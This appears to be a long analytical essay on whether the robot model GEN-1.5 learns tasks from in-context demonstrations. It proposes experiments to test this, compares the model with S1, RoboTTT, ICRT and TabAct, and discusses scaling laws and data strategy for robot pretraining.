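The search is useful evidence against an exact match, such as a scene described as "scooping a block into a bowl with a dustpan", but it can only find actions that the descriptions mention. If the scenes totalled half a million hours, they would average about 16 minutes each. A description of a scene that long might read "cleaning a kitchen" and omit the ten seconds in which a person pushed crumbs onto a dustpan and tipped them into a bin.

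Similar movements can also have very different descriptions. A baker who pushes chopped nuts onto a scraper and drops them into a mixing bowl makes nearly the same movement as the robot, but the scene might rank far down the list because its description mentions a baker, nuts and a scraper. A scene described as "buying a dustpan and a bowl" would rank high but teach the robot nothing about scooping.

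A search by movement would address both problems. The company could cut the recordings into pieces of a few seconds and compare the paths of the grippers relative to the objects they touch. It could also compare the model's internal representations of the pieces with its representation of the test task. Both methods would be imperfect, since similar movements can serve different purposes, but they would cover events that the descriptions omit. The post presents the language search only for the sweeping task. Searching by both language and movement for all ten prompted tasks would show whether the robot succeeds more often on tasks with close matches.

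### Removing or replacing the prompt

Changing the prompt could show what the robot takes from a demonstration, without any new training. The simplest test is to leave the demonstration out. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoboICL* with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that they used to control a robot arm. Its average progress score on three real-world tasks was about 14 out of 100 with no demonstration, 63 with one and 79 with three. But Bao and colleagues cite another study in which a single demonstration gave no overall gain to language models that controlled a robot directly.

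An empty prompt would leave more of GEN-1.5's 30-second window for the robot's own observations, and that extra room alone might help the robot. Filling the same number of seconds with a recording of a motionless robot would avoid this, but it might encourage the model to stay still. Testing both prompts would show whether the choice matters.

A large gap between prompted and unprompted attempts would show that the demonstration matters, but not whether the robot is learning the task or recognising it. Without a prompt, the robot may fail only because nothing indicates which task to do. GEN-1.5 also accepts language, so comparing the demonstration with a written instruction would help tell the two apart. "Open the jar" identifies the task but gives almost no information about how to move. If the instruction worked as well as the demonstration, the skill must have come from pretraining. If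 the demonstration worked much better, it might have conveyed something about how to do the task, although the model might also just be bad at following instructions.

The next step is to test a mismatched prompt, such as a demonstration of folding paper when the only object on the table is a jar. If the robot opened the jar as often as it did after the right demonstration, the content of the demonstration would not matter, much as it often did not matter whether labels were correct in language prompts. A mismatched prompt is a stricter comparison than no prompt because any demonstration might help by signalling that the robot should manipulate something.

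### Two prompts for one scene

A robot cannot carry out the task in a mismatched prompt, so it may fall back on the obvious task even if it normally follows demonstrations. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using a scene in which several tasks are possible. They describe a test called LIBERO-CF, in which robot models received alternative instructions in familiar scenes but often did the task usually associated with the scene.

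With GEN-1.5, an operator could put a closed jar and a closed pouch on the table, show one of the two tasks and record which one the robot attempts:

effect of the prompt = P(jar | jar demonstration) − P(jar | pouch demonstration)

The effect would be 0 if the robot ignored the demonstration when choosing a task and 1 if it always followed it. The test needs few trials. If the robot went for the jar in nine of ten attempts after the jar demonstration and in one of ten after the pouch demonstration, chance would produce a split that lopsided only about once in a thousand experiments. Counting attempts separately from successes would also avoid mistaking a failure caused by a slippery lid for a misunderstanding.

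Generalist AI's live recording of the two pouch prompts is partial evidence that the prompt selects the task, because the robot did different things with the same object. As with the chained prompts, though, the robot could have done the second step just because the pouch was open. Starting every trial with the same half-open pouch and alternating the two prompts would rule out this explanation.

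### Changing details within a demonstration

Even a perfect result on the jar and pouch would only show that the robot recognises the task. Testing whether it learns more than the task's identity requires a smaller change. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) takes this approach with language models and examines which components of a task a model recovers from its examples. Huang and colleagues suggest a robot version in which a demonstrator selects a certain number of parts for a kit. The robot's selection should change if that number changes, but stay the same if only the demonstrator changes.

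Another test would alter the recorded movements. An operator could keep the video of a jar being opened but replace the movement commands with those from another recording, or reverse the direction of the twist. This is the closest physical counterpart to wrong labels. If the success rate barely changed, the model would be identifying the task from the images and supplying its own movements. GEN-1.5 has sometimes copied a person's bare hands, which suggests that it can sometimes do without recorded commands. A drop in the success rate would be harder to interpret, because movements that contradict the images might confuse the model whether or not it normally learns from recorded movements.

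A jar with a reversed thread would avoid the contradiction, since the lid would turn clockwise in both the video and the commands. Pretraining would then favour the wrong direction. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99.9% probability to a lid opening anticlockwise. If the demonstration is 50 times as likely under a reversed thread, the probability that this lid opens clockwise should rise to only about 5%. The demonstration would have to be about a thousand times as likely to make the two directions equally probable. A robot that turned the lid clockwise at the first attempt would therefore have put a great deal of weight on the demonstration. If it tried anticlockwise first, it might still have detected the reversed thread in the prompt but given more weight to its pretraining.

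### Tasks at increasing distances from training

Skild AI tested its own model at five levels of difficulty, from objects in their usual places to a layout that forces half of the actions onto the other arm. It measured how far each test was from the training conditions separately from how far it was from the demonstration. This is sensible because a robot could fail in an unfamiliar scene even if it had interpreted the prompt correctly. The levels change the objects and their positions but not the task.

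To vary the task, one could extend Huang and colleagues' three cases with a fourth that requires a new movement:

| What is new | What pretraining supplies | What the demonstration has to supply | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole task | Which task to do | Open the jar or stack the cups |
| The combination | Each step | Which steps, and in what order | Put a coin under a cup, then stack another on top |
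| The rule | The objects and movements | How the objects relate to their destinations | Put each size of block in an arbitrarily chosen slot |
| The movement | How to grip the object | The movement itself | Open an unfamiliar push-and-slide latch |

Success rates would probably fall from the top row to the bottom whether GEN-1.5 is learning tasks or only recognising them, so it is more informative to measure how much the correct demonstration adds to the no-prompt rate. This benefit should nearly disappear in the last two rows if GEN-1.5 only recognises tasks, but some of it should remain if the model can learn. The company would have to search its own data to choose the tasks fairly, since outsiders cannot tell which combinations and movements the data contains.

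Existing results suggest that the lower rows will be difficult. Huang and colleagues describe Show-Harness, a system that could follow a procedure from a video but had much more trouble working out unfamiliar controls. When nobody explained what the commands did, it succeeded in one of 20 episodes and identified 23.3% of the commands correctly.

The rule test would fit into GEN-1.5's window, because two placements of about six seconds each are enough to identify which slot each size of block belongs in. With three sizes and three slots, there are six ways to give each size its own slot, so a robot that guessed would place all three blocks correctly one time in six. The operator would choose a new assignment at random for every trial, so the model could not have stored the answer in pretraining.

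## Have other robot models learned this way, and were they trained to?

Several other robot models can imitate a demonstration placed in their input, but their developers trained them to do it. So far, Generalist AI appears to be the only developer to report that a robot model picked up the ability without such training.

### Training on pairs of recordings

Most of them used some version of the paired training from the 2017 block-stacking experiment, in which the policy receives one recording of a task and has to predict the actions in another. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *ICLR*), for example, join several recordings with the same written label, such as "Poke the lion", into one long sequence. The policy learns to predict the actions in the later recordings, with the earlier ones serving as demonstrations.

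A well-known example is ICRT, which Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction*. ICRT is a transformer that predicts what comes next in a stream of camera images, arm positions and actions. Its prompts are recordings that people made by teleoperating the robot. In tests with a real robot arm, ICRT could carry out new tasks from such a prompt, even when the objects were arranged differently.

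ICRT's training objective is similar to GEN-1.5's, since both models predict the next action from what came before. The main difference is that ICRT's training sequences jump from one recording of a task to another, while each of GEN-1.5's comes from a single continuous recording. ICRT was therefore trained throughout on the kind of jump that a physical prompt creates.

To pair recordings, someone has to know which ones show the same task. This is easy in a laboratory where people record one task at a time. It is much harder with half a million hours of ordinary work, in which a person may move between dozens of unlabeled jobs.

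Pairing also makes a small dataset look larger than it is. A task with m recordings yields m(m − 1) ordered pairs, because each recording can serve as the demonstration for every other one. ICRT's training data contained 1,098 recordings of 29 tasks. If these were spread evenly, there were about 38 recordings per task and about 40,000 pairs in total, but the policy still practised on only 29 tasks.

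### How many different tasks does it take?

*What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the number of tasks matters more than the number of recordings. The researchers built a model called Behavior Prompting Policy and trained it on pairs. Much of the work used simulated drawing, because a program can generate as many different drawings as needed.

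The full training set had 2,000 drawings with five demonstrations each. This gives 40,000 ordered pairs, the same as the estimate for ICRT, but across about 70 times as many tasks. For the test, a person drew 50 new figures, and the robot had to redraw each one after a single demonstration, on a board turned to a different angle. Its error was 80.7% lower than that of a similar policy that received only a picture of the finished drawing. With a real arm and marker, the reduction was 47.9%.

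Patel and colleagues then varied the training data and found that the policy could follow demonstrations of new tasks only after training on enough different ones. With the total number of demonstrations fixed, training on more drawings with fewer demonstrations of each worked better. The error on new drawings kept falling until the training set contained roughly 1,000 drawings. In a simulated tabletop environment, where the new tasks recombined familiar steps, a few hundred training tasks were enough for demonstrations to help.

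With very few tasks, a demonstration can even work worse than words. In another experiment, two robot arms learned three ways to fold a sweater (left sleeve, right sleeve and bottom up). The version of the policy prompted with language succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts, while the version prompted with demonstrations succeeded in 59. In 12 of its 16 failures, the demonstration version performed all or part of a different fold, often quite competently, which shows that it could fold but had misidentified the task.

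This is probably because a few words are enough to tell three folds apart, while a demonstration also contains irrelevant details, such as how long the person took and exactly where the sweater lay. A policy trained on three tasks can end up relying on these details, but they are much less likely to work as cues across a training set of 2,000 tasks.

The drawing experiments also suggest how the policy uses a demonstration. At each moment, it attended most to the part of the demonstration that looked like the current state of the drawing. When the researchers erased part of a drawing halfway through, the policy's attention jumped back to the matching earlier part and then moved forward again. This resembles how an induction head looks up a similar earlier moment.

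Slowing the demonstration by a factor of 1.25 raised the average drawing error only from 3.43 to 3.64, and inserting three pauses raised it to 4.26. The error should have risen much more if the policy had been matching the demonstration's timing. Removing the recorded actions made the policy less accurate on new drawings, so it was using the movements as well as the images.

GEN-1.5's training data probably covered far more than 1,000 tasks. However, Patel and colleagues trained every version of their policy on pairs, so their results show that paired training needs variety, but not whether variety is enough without pairs. Their demonstrations and tests also used the same scene and objects, whereas a physical prompt for GEN-1.5 can come from a different room.

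### S1: a demonstration as the only instruction

Skild AI applied paired training on a much larger scale. It pretrained S1, announced in August 2026, on episodes in which a demonstration was the only indication of the task. The data were so varied that a scene often permitted several tasks, so the model had to infer the right one from the demonstration. If it had also received words such as "open the jar", it could have lowered its error by relying on them instead.

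Skild AI describes this as meta-learning, with pretraining as the outer loop and the robot's use of a new demonstration as the inner loop, whereas Generalist AI did not use a meta-learning loop.

The demonstrations in S1's training could also come from a different scene, camera angle or body than the episode that followed. S1 was therefore trained to imitate demonstrations by a different body, which GEN-1.5 can do "in some cases" without any known training for it. The prompt for S1 can be a first-person video of someone doing the task by hand.

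The company showed S1 doing four tasks that it says were not in the training data: potting a plant, cooking a pancake, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The tasks took up to ten minutes and involved dozens of steps. For the plant, an employee recorded the demonstration from 9:16 to 9:22 pm, and the robot started work at 9:27, 11 minutes after recording began. Setting up the scene beforehand had taken twice that long.

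Skild AI says some of the movements were also new to the model, including digging a hole in the soil and flipping the pancake. If so, S1 did more than put familiar steps in a new order. As with GEN-1.5, outsiders can't search the training data to check.

In two examples, S1 adapted the demonstration instead of copying it exactly. When the demonstration used a watering can but only a cup of water was available, the robot used the cup. When a person in the demonstration dropped an egg too early and made a mess, the robot did the same step with a controlled movement. Two examples don't show how often S1 does this, but they suggest that it extracts the purpose of a step as well as its movements.

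Skild AI did measure success on separate, unseen tasks, in a study that varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. At 100,000 hours, the model prompted with a demonstration completed 66% of steps, while one prompted with language completed 9%. The two models had the same data, computation and architecture, except for the component that reads the prompt. This is good evidence that the demonstration supplied something that the written instruction did not.

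The 66% is S1's success rate on individual steps, not whole tasks. When the robot failed a step, a person stepped in so that the evaluators could also grade the later steps. If a task had ten independent steps, each with a 66% chance of success, the robot would complete all of them without help less than 2% of the time (0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016). S1's true rate for whole tasks may well be higher, because real steps differ in difficulty and S1 often tries again after a mistake. GEN-1.5's 59% is for whole attempts, but at much simpler tasks.

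Skild AI also estimated how much fine-tuning the single demonstration replaced. The language-prompted policy needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to reach 66%, and it reached 86% with 2,000. As with GEN-1.5, a demonstration in the input got the model started quickly, but fine-tuning on much more data gave a better result.

### RoboTTT: a longer memory

A ten-minute demonstration is useful only if the model can hold it in memory. Most robot models receive only the current observation or a few recent ones. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) extended this history to about 8,000 timesteps, or more than four minutes, by adding a new type of memory to Nvidia's robot model GR00T N1.7.

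A transformer normally keeps a record of every earlier moment in its context, so its work grows as the context gets longer. RoboTTT compresses the past into a small network inside the model. The weights of this network, called fast weights, change at every timestep:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇‖f(K_t) − V_t‖²

Here f is the small network, W_t is its list of weights at time t, and K_t and V_t are two encodings of that moment. Each update makes the network slightly better at returning V_t when given K_t. Later, the model can give the network an encoding of its current situation and get back information about similar past moments.

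RoboTTT therefore takes gradient steps while the robot works, which makes it a borderline case of in-context learning. These steps change only the fast weights, and they reduce an internal memory error rather than the error on the task's actions. The fast weights return to the same starting values at the beginning of each attempt, so the effect of a demonstration is lost, much as it is in GEN-1.5 when a prompt leaves the context window.

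Pretraining with a longer memory raised the robot's average completion score on three assembly tasks from 43.9% with about 1,000 timesteps of context to 71.5% with 8,000. The score includes partial credit, so it is not a success rate. Before these tests, Jiang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on five to eight hours of robot data for each task. The increase shows that a long memory helps with tasks the robot has practised, but it does not measure one-shot imitation.

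For one-shot imitation, the researchers trained the model to assemble an electronic circuit that had 80 possible configurations, with different components and orders of assembly. For each of 20 configurations, the robot stayed still while its cameras recorded people building the circuit by hand. The researchers joined each of these videos to a robot recording of the same configuration and calculated the prediction error only on the robot's part. The written instruction was always "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which circuit to build.

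RoboTTT built the right circuit in 6 of 10 attempts when given a silent video of a configuration outside the training set, and in 13 of 20 when given the configuration in writing. The video was therefore about as useful as the written specification, as far as such small samples can show.

The researchers trained a version of the model the same way but with a different memory, Gated DeltaNet, which does not take gradient steps while the robot works. This version failed all 10 attempts, picking up the wrong components or assembling them in the wrong order. So besides training on pairs, the model needed a memory from which it could retrieve the details of the demonstration.

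RoboTTT's unseen circuits were new configurations of a task on which it had hours of practice. They were less novel than Skild AI claims the pancake task was, and probably less novel than GEN-1.5's ten tasks, since Generalist AI did not fine-tune its model on any of those tasks before prompting it.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to use its context from mistakes. They recorded attempts in which a person took over whenever the robot went wrong, then kept the mistakes in the input and trained the model to predict the corrections that followed. This improved the two models with long memory by 33% on average, compared with 13% for training on the corrections alone, which is a common approach.

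That result makes it more plausible that error recovery in human recordings helped produce GEN-1.5's abilities, as Jim Fan, a co-author of the paper, has suggested. But Generalist AI trained its model to predict all the movements, including the mistakes, so the two methods differ.

### When a model copies itself

A long history can also make a policy worse. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, gives the clearest case. The team wanted its robot model to adapt to an unfamiliar robot by using the model's own earlier behavior in the same attempt. The model's context contained several short segments, each with what the robot saw, its arm positions and its actions.

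At first, the team always supplied the most recent segments. The policy reached a low training error but performed poorly on actual tasks because it had learned to copy its last actions, which left it no good way to stop, turn or correct itself. Huang and colleagues warn of the same shortcut.

The team solved the problem by drawing the context from a random point in the episode during training. The segments could then come from long before the current moment, so repeating their actions no longer worked. The policy had to learn from features that stay the same throughout an episode, such as how fast the robot moves and how it grasps objects. After training, the team could again supply the most recent segments.

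Jiang and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. When they gave the original GR00T model one earlier image along with the current one, its score on assembling a toy car fell from 57% to 39.5%. The same change raised complete successes on the circuit task from 3 to 8 out of 20, so whether a little history helps seems to depend on the task.

During training, GEN-1.5's history always ran up to the current moment, the same condition that caused problems for the Qwen model. Yet GEN-1.5 can use a demonstration that ended many seconds earlier. This may be because more varied data made copying less useful, the 30-second window contained more useful repetition, or one of Generalist AI's undisclosed architecture changes helped. The Qwen team's solution also introduced time gaps between the context and the present, which GEN-1.5 first encountered when people began to prompt it.

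### Models that never trained on robot data

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used models pretrained without any robot data. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained to fill in a missing value in a table by using the other rows. Given the sizes, locations and prices of 200 houses, it can estimate the price of another house from its size and location without further training.

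The method, TabAct, turns a demonstration into such a table. Each moment becomes a row with a compressed description of the camera images, the position of the arm, and the eight actions that followed. The robot's current observation becomes a new row with the actions missing. The model fills them in, the robot carries them out, and the process repeats. The model's weights stay fixed, as do those of the separate image model that produces the descriptions.

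With one demonstration, TabAct succeeded in 62.7% of attempts at unseen tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and in 49.3% of attempts at those from a second set, Meta-World. Five demonstrations raised these rates to 81.3% and 84.5%. Xu and colleagues also tested three models trained on robot data specifically to imitate from context. On LIBERO, ICRT succeeded in 23.3% of attempts, the model by Nguyen and colleagues in 23.9%, and the one from *ContextFlow* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) in 27.2%.

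One experiment varied only the demonstration, in a single scene where the robot could open a drawer or put a bowl on a cabinet or a plate. TabAct did the demonstrated task in 75.6% of attempts, while none of the three robot-trained models managed more than 4.4%. In 87 of 180 attempts, ContextFlow did one of its training tasks instead. The three robot-trained models could control the robot well enough, since they succeeded at least 85% of the time when the demonstration showed a task from their training. They had mostly learned to recognise familiar tasks rather than to follow demonstrations of new ones.

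This result counts against those three models but not against paired training in general. Each part of LIBERO supplied only seven training tasks, while Patel and colleagues needed hundreds in their experiments before demonstrations of new tasks became useful. *ContextFlow* itself reports better results after training on other data. In tests on unseen configurations, its model matched larger policies fine-tuned for each task.

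Some of TabAct's success comes from simple lookup. Xu and colleagues also tested a method that finds the most similar moment in the demonstration and repeats the action taken there. It succeeded in 41.8% of attempts on LIBERO and 38.1% on Meta-World, well ahead of the three robot-trained models. Generalist AI has not reported results for such a lookup on its ten tasks. If it reached 40% there too, pretraining would explain less of GEN-1.5's 59% than it seems to.

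The tabular models were trained for in-context learning, although not with robots. In every pretraining example, they had to predict a value from other rows in the same context, so they are not a second case of the ability appearing without training for it. They do show that a model can learn to use examples in one domain and then apply the skill in another, so repeated physical work is not the only possible source of the skill. GEN-1.5 probably didn't get it from tables or text, since Generalist AI says it trained its models from the ground up on physical experience.

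TabAct is also far from replacing robot models. Xu and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and it typically took almost a second to compute each set of eight actions. It has no memory of earlier steps in its current attempt, because its input contains only the current observation and the table.

### Does the ability arise naturally?

Paxton reviewed several of these results in late August 2026, along with video-based models from the startup Rhoda and from Ant Group's RobbyAnt team. He judged that, unlike in language models, the ability does not seem to arise naturally in robot models. Generalist AI's report on GEN-1.5 conflicts with that view.

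Paxton's judgment fits what developers do. ICRT, Behavior Prompting Policy, RoboTTT and S1 were all trained to act on demonstrations. The method works and, judging by S1, can extend to tasks many times longer than GEN-1.5's.

It is much less clear that such training is necessary. A team that trains for an ability does not find out whether it would have appeared anyway. A fair test needs a long context, varied data and someone who tries a prompt. Very few models have met all three conditions, so there are few known failures to compare with Generalist AI's success. That success is a single case, and it is evidence against Paxton's generalisation only if GEN-1.5 does much worse at the ten tasks without a prompt.

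Skild AI has what it needs to compare paired and continuous training directly. It could train one model on pairs and another on the same recordings played continuously, with the same architecture and amount of computation, and then give both the same demonstrations. The difference in success would show how much paired training contributes. If the continuously trained model did nearly as well, developers wouldn't need to sort recordings by task.

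Researchers could run a smaller version with the drawing benchmark, whose code and data are public. They would generate uncut recordings of the robot making the same drawing several times in a row on a moving board, and train a policy on them to predict the next action. Then they would splice in a demonstration of a new drawing. If the policy followed it, repetition would be enough to produce the ability on a small scale. Varying the number of different drawings would show whether the threshold is still around 1,000.

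The results in the following table cannot be used to rank the systems because the tasks and scoring rules differ. For example, the scores cover a whole attempt at opening a jar, a single step in cooking a pancake, and the accuracy of a drawing.

| System | How it learned to use context | Prompt | Task length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | Next-action prediction on continuous recordings, no paired training | 3- to 12-second recording from handheld grippers or a robot | Seconds | 59% of attempts at ten tasks |
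| S1 | Pretraining on episodes with a demonstration as the only instruction | One video of a person doing the task | Up to 10 minutes | 66% of steps on unseen tasks, with human help after failures |
| RoboTTT | Training on human videos paired with robot recordings | One video of a person building a circuit | About 1 minute | 6 of 10 unseen circuits |
| Behavior Prompting Policy | Training on pairs from up to 2,000 tasks | One recording with actions | One drawing or a tabletop task of one or two steps | 80.7% less error on new simulated drawings than with a picture of the result |
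| ICRT | Training on sequences of recordings of the same task | Teleoperated recordings | Single tabletop tasks | New tasks on a real arm; 23.3% in a later test on LIBERO |
| TabAct | Pretraining on numerical tables, no robot data | One simulated demonstration, converted into a table | Single tabletop tasks | 62.7% on LIBERO, 49.3% on Meta-World |

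## What does the result imply for scaling robot pretraining?

Generalist AI concludes from GEN-1.5 that once pretraining passes a certain threshold, "the cost of adaptation becomes negligible". Every trend it measured was towards faster and cheaper adaptation, and it does not yet see where the improvement levels off. If this is right, a robotics company should put most of its money into one very large pretraining run and spend almost nothing on teaching the robot each new job.

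The company's record fits the claim about adaptation. GEN-0 needed more than 550 hours of task data for its best results, GEN-1 needed about an hour, and GEN-1.5 reaches a 59% success rate with a few seconds. But GEN-1.5's tasks are shorter and its success rate is lower, so these figures aren't directly comparable. The threshold hasn't been quantified either. 华尔街见闻 notes that the company has published neither the total amount of data used for GEN-1.5 nor the model's exact size, so another developer would not know how much pretraining to aim for.

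It is also unclear how much of the progress came from scale. If the collection kept growing by 10,000 hours a week after passing half a million in April 2026, it held about 700,000 hours by late August, or 2.6 times as much as GEN-0 had. That increase is modest compared with the drop in task data from hundreds of hours to seconds. Training also went on for much longer. Generalist AI built a system for GEN-0 that could process 6.85 years of recordings per day. At that rate, eight months of training would cover 700,000 hours about 20 times. Meanwhile, the engineers changed the architecture and the training algorithm. The evidence about data and model size on their own therefore has to come from GEN-0.

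### GEN-0's scaling law

Generalist AI pretrained copies of GEN-0 on subsets of its 270,000 hours of recordings, then fine-tuned each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks and measured its next-action error on held-out recordings. The error followed a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, counted in recorded action sequences, and L(D) is the error on a given task after fine-tuning. D_c and α are constants that the researchers fit to the measurements. The exponent α determines how quickly more data lowers the error.

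The text of the post gives no value for α. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would multiply the error by 2^−0.1, or about 0.93, a cut of about 7%. Halving the error would take 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data.

| Pretraining data | Remaining error if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1× | 100% |
| 2× | 93% |
| 10× | 79% |
| 100× | 63% |
| 1,024× | 50% |

Multiplying 270,000 hours of data by 1,024 gives about 276 million hours, which would take more than 500 years to collect at 10,000 hours a week. With an α of 0.3, halving the error would take only about ten times the data, which could be collected in less than five years at the same rate. Anyone who plans to spend heavily on data therefore needs to know the exponent and which tasks it holds for.

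The company uses the law to make forecasts for its partners. For example, it has estimated the error that a model for sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes would have after pretraining on a billion action sequences. It can also estimate how much less task-specific data a partner would need with more pretraining.

The formula has no floor, so it implies that enough data would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. A more realistic formula adds a constant E for the part that no model can predict, such as a packer's inconsistency:

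L(D) = E + (D_c / D)^α

If E made up 40% of the current error, doubling the data would cut the total by 4% instead of 7%. The error would never fall below E, but the difference would be easy to miss over one or two doublings. The fact that the company does not yet see the curve flatten is therefore only weak evidence that more data can reduce the error much further.

More data also helped only when the model was large enough. The version with 1 billion weights stopped improving early, while the versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving for longer. Generalist AI compares the small model's behaviour to ossification, a term from language model research for when a model's weights become so fixed that it stops learning from new data.

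Earlier studies had found ossification in language models with only about 10 million weights. The company infers that physical skill needs larger models than language does. It cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement come easily to people but take more computation than abstract reasoning. The comparison is loose because the language models were trained on different data with a different measure of error. None of the three robot models had between 1 and 6 billion weights, so the change could have happened anywhere in that range. Still, a laboratory that kept training a 1-billion-weight model on more data could have wrongly concluded that scaling does not work for robots.

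Robot trials supported the law. Generalist AI fine-tuned several pretrained versions on 5.6 hours of task data and compared them in blind tests. The versions with more pretraining data succeeded more often on average. Lower error coincided with better performance in this case, but only for fine-tuned models.

### Why lower error does not forecast one-shot success

GEN-0's law describes the error of a fine-tuned model on ordinary recordings. A physical prompt involves no fine-tuning, and it joins two recordings in a way that never occurs in the held-out data. The held-out error could therefore fall without the model getting better at following prompts.

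The reverse could happen too, because a new ability may barely affect the average. In the earlier example of a packer putting bottles into boxes, using one previous cycle cut a model's error from 26 to 1.96 cm². Suppose that such moments make up 1% of the recordings, and that the average error at all other moments is 10 cm². Learning to use the previous cycle, the skill behind prompting, then lowers the overall error from 10.16 to 9.92 cm², or by 2.4%, which could look like a slight dip on a chart of the training run. Doubling the data would lower the error about three times as much with an α of 0.1.

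Average error also gives a lot of weight to moments that hardly matter. *FACTR 2* (Oh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies contact-heavy tasks, such as fitting belts around pulleys and screwing on a cap. The researchers observed that robots mostly fail while lining things up just before contact, and during contact itself. On the belt task, the model's held-out error was also higher in these phases than when the arm moved through free space. When the researchers trained a policy on the same recordings but sampled the last second before each contact five times as often, the robot's score on the belt task rose from 43% to 77%.

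The average error can mislead. If an arm spends 90% of its time in free space, with an error of 1, and 10% near contact, with an error of 3, the average is 1.2. Reducing the free-space error by 20% lowers the average by 15%, although the robot still fumbles every insertion. Halving the error near contact lowers the average by only 12.5%, but would probably help the robot much more.

Other evidence on held-out error is mixed. *FlowEval* (Zhang, Yakunin et al., 2026) cites two studies in which it poorly predicted how well several pretrained models performed on robots. The paper also cites an analysis in which policies with lower training error had higher held-out error yet succeeded more often. But neither of the two studies tested flow matching, a now common way for models to generate actions, so held-out error may better predict the performance of newer policies.

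### Skild AI's study

Skild AI measured how the success of prompted robots changes with the amount of pretraining, which Generalist AI has not reported. It trained pairs of policies on datasets that ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. In each pair, one policy received a video demonstration as its prompt and the other received a written instruction, but their training was otherwise the same. Skild AI tested the policies on tasks from the training data and on unseen tasks.

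| Pretraining data | Test tasks | Demonstration prompt | Language prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | Seen | 43% | 53% |
| 100,000 hours | Unseen | 66% | 9% |

With the smallest dataset, language instructions worked better than demonstrations on seen tasks. Skild AI suggests that a few words are enough to identify a familiar task, whereas a video contains so much detail that a model trained on little data can rely on the wrong parts. With more data, the demonstration policy did moderately better on these tasks too. The company thinks this is because an instruction allows many ways of doing a task, while a demonstration shows one.

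On unseen tasks, the language policy improved slowly and reached only 9%. The instruction "flip the pancake" helps little if the model has not learned which movement it describes, and there may be no short instruction for an unfamiliar sequence of steps, whereas a demonstration shows both the movements and their order.

The percentages are averages over steps, and a person corrects each failed step so the robot can continue. A robot that fails only the second of five steps therefore scores 80% on a task it would have failed by itself. The scoring is the same for both policies, so the large gap between them is meaningful, but the scores don't show how often one mistake would make the rest of the task fail.

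Skild AI estimated, by interpolating between its measurements, that the language policy needed fine-tuning on about 380 teleoperated demonstrations to match the single video. With 2,000 demonstrations, it reached 86%. If each demonstration took two minutes, recording 380 would take almost 13 hours. Recording one video is far less work, although a language policy that started out better would need fewer demonstrations to match it.

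The study is good evidence that scale helps a model trained for in-context imitation. It does not show that scale produces the ability without that training, because every demonstration policy in the study was trained to follow demonstrations throughout pretraining. GEN-1.5 is the only reported case of the ability arising without such training, and one success rate from one stage of training is not enough to show how the ability changes with scale.

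Small experiments can mislead, as the results at 1,000 hours and GEN-0's 1-billion-weight model both show. A team that tested only at 1,000 hours, and only on seen tasks, would have chosen language prompts.

### What to collect and how to train on it

A developer who wants a promptable robot can train it on pairs of demonstrations, as Skild AI did, or train it on continuous recordings and hope that it becomes promptable. Continuous recordings are easier to obtain because nobody has to sort them by task. Skild AI writes that for every dollar it spends on collecting data, it spends three on quality control, which includes checking that each recording shows a coherent task with accurate labels.

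Suppose that an hour of checked and sorted data costs four times as much as an hour of raw data. The same budget then buys four times as many raw hours, which would lower the error by about 13% with an α of 0.1. Checking and sorting are worth the money if they lower the error by more than that. The real difference in cost is probably smaller, because raw recordings need some checking too.

The two approaches can also be combined. Generalist AI could briefly continue training GEN-1.5 on paired recordings and test it on the ten tasks again. If a few hundred hours of pairs raised the 59% substantially, the cheapest method might be to pretrain on raw recordings and sort only a small part of the data.

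A longer context window would allow longer demonstrations, and in the RoboTTT experiments, robots did better on long assembly tasks with more context. If the ability to imitate a prompt came from training on repeated work, a longer window might also let a model learn it from more of the recordings a company already has. For example, a five-minute window can hold two full cycles of a two-minute job, while a 30-second window can't.

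Computation limits how long the window can be. In a standard transformer, the number of comparisons between moments grows roughly with the square of the window's length. A ten-minute window, 20 times as long as GEN-1.5's, would need about 400 times as many comparisons, unless the model compresses its memory as RoboTTT does.

Generalist AI found with GEN-0 that the quality and diversity of data matter more than the amount. It compared models pretrained on eight datasets from several data-collection partners. In some datasets people did specific tasks, in others they did whatever they liked, and the rest lay in between. After fine-tuning, the highest error on dexterity tasks was about 5% above the lowest. With an α of 0.1, closing that gap would take nearly 60% more data. The text of the post does not give the size of each dataset, so differences in volume could explain part of the gap.

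The best dataset also depends on the measure used. On tasks from real businesses, the dataset with the highest prediction error had the lowest reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects whether a model commits to one of the available options. Generalist AI finds that models with low values on both measures tend to do better after fine-tuning. Models with high error and low divergence keep a wider range of behaviours, which can help if reinforcement learning follows, so a team planning to use it might want recordings that another team would reject.

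### How much fine-tuning remains?

Skild AI argues that the main, and perhaps only, purpose of pretraining is to make in-context learning possible. It reasons that a policy trained from scratch can match the best performance of a fine-tuned pretrained model when there is ample data for the task. It cites *FACTR 2*, which Skild AI co-founder Deepak Pathak co-wrote.

*FACTR 2* provides only indirect support. It collected 250 demonstrations per task and trained from scratch the part of each policy that produces actions, on top of an image model pretrained on ordinary pictures. The version that oversampled the moments before contact averaged about 82% progress across five tasks, which shows that a policy can do well without robot pretraining. But the paper compares ways of using force information, and none of its policies started from a pretrained robot model, so it cannot show that pretraining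 would have added nothing.

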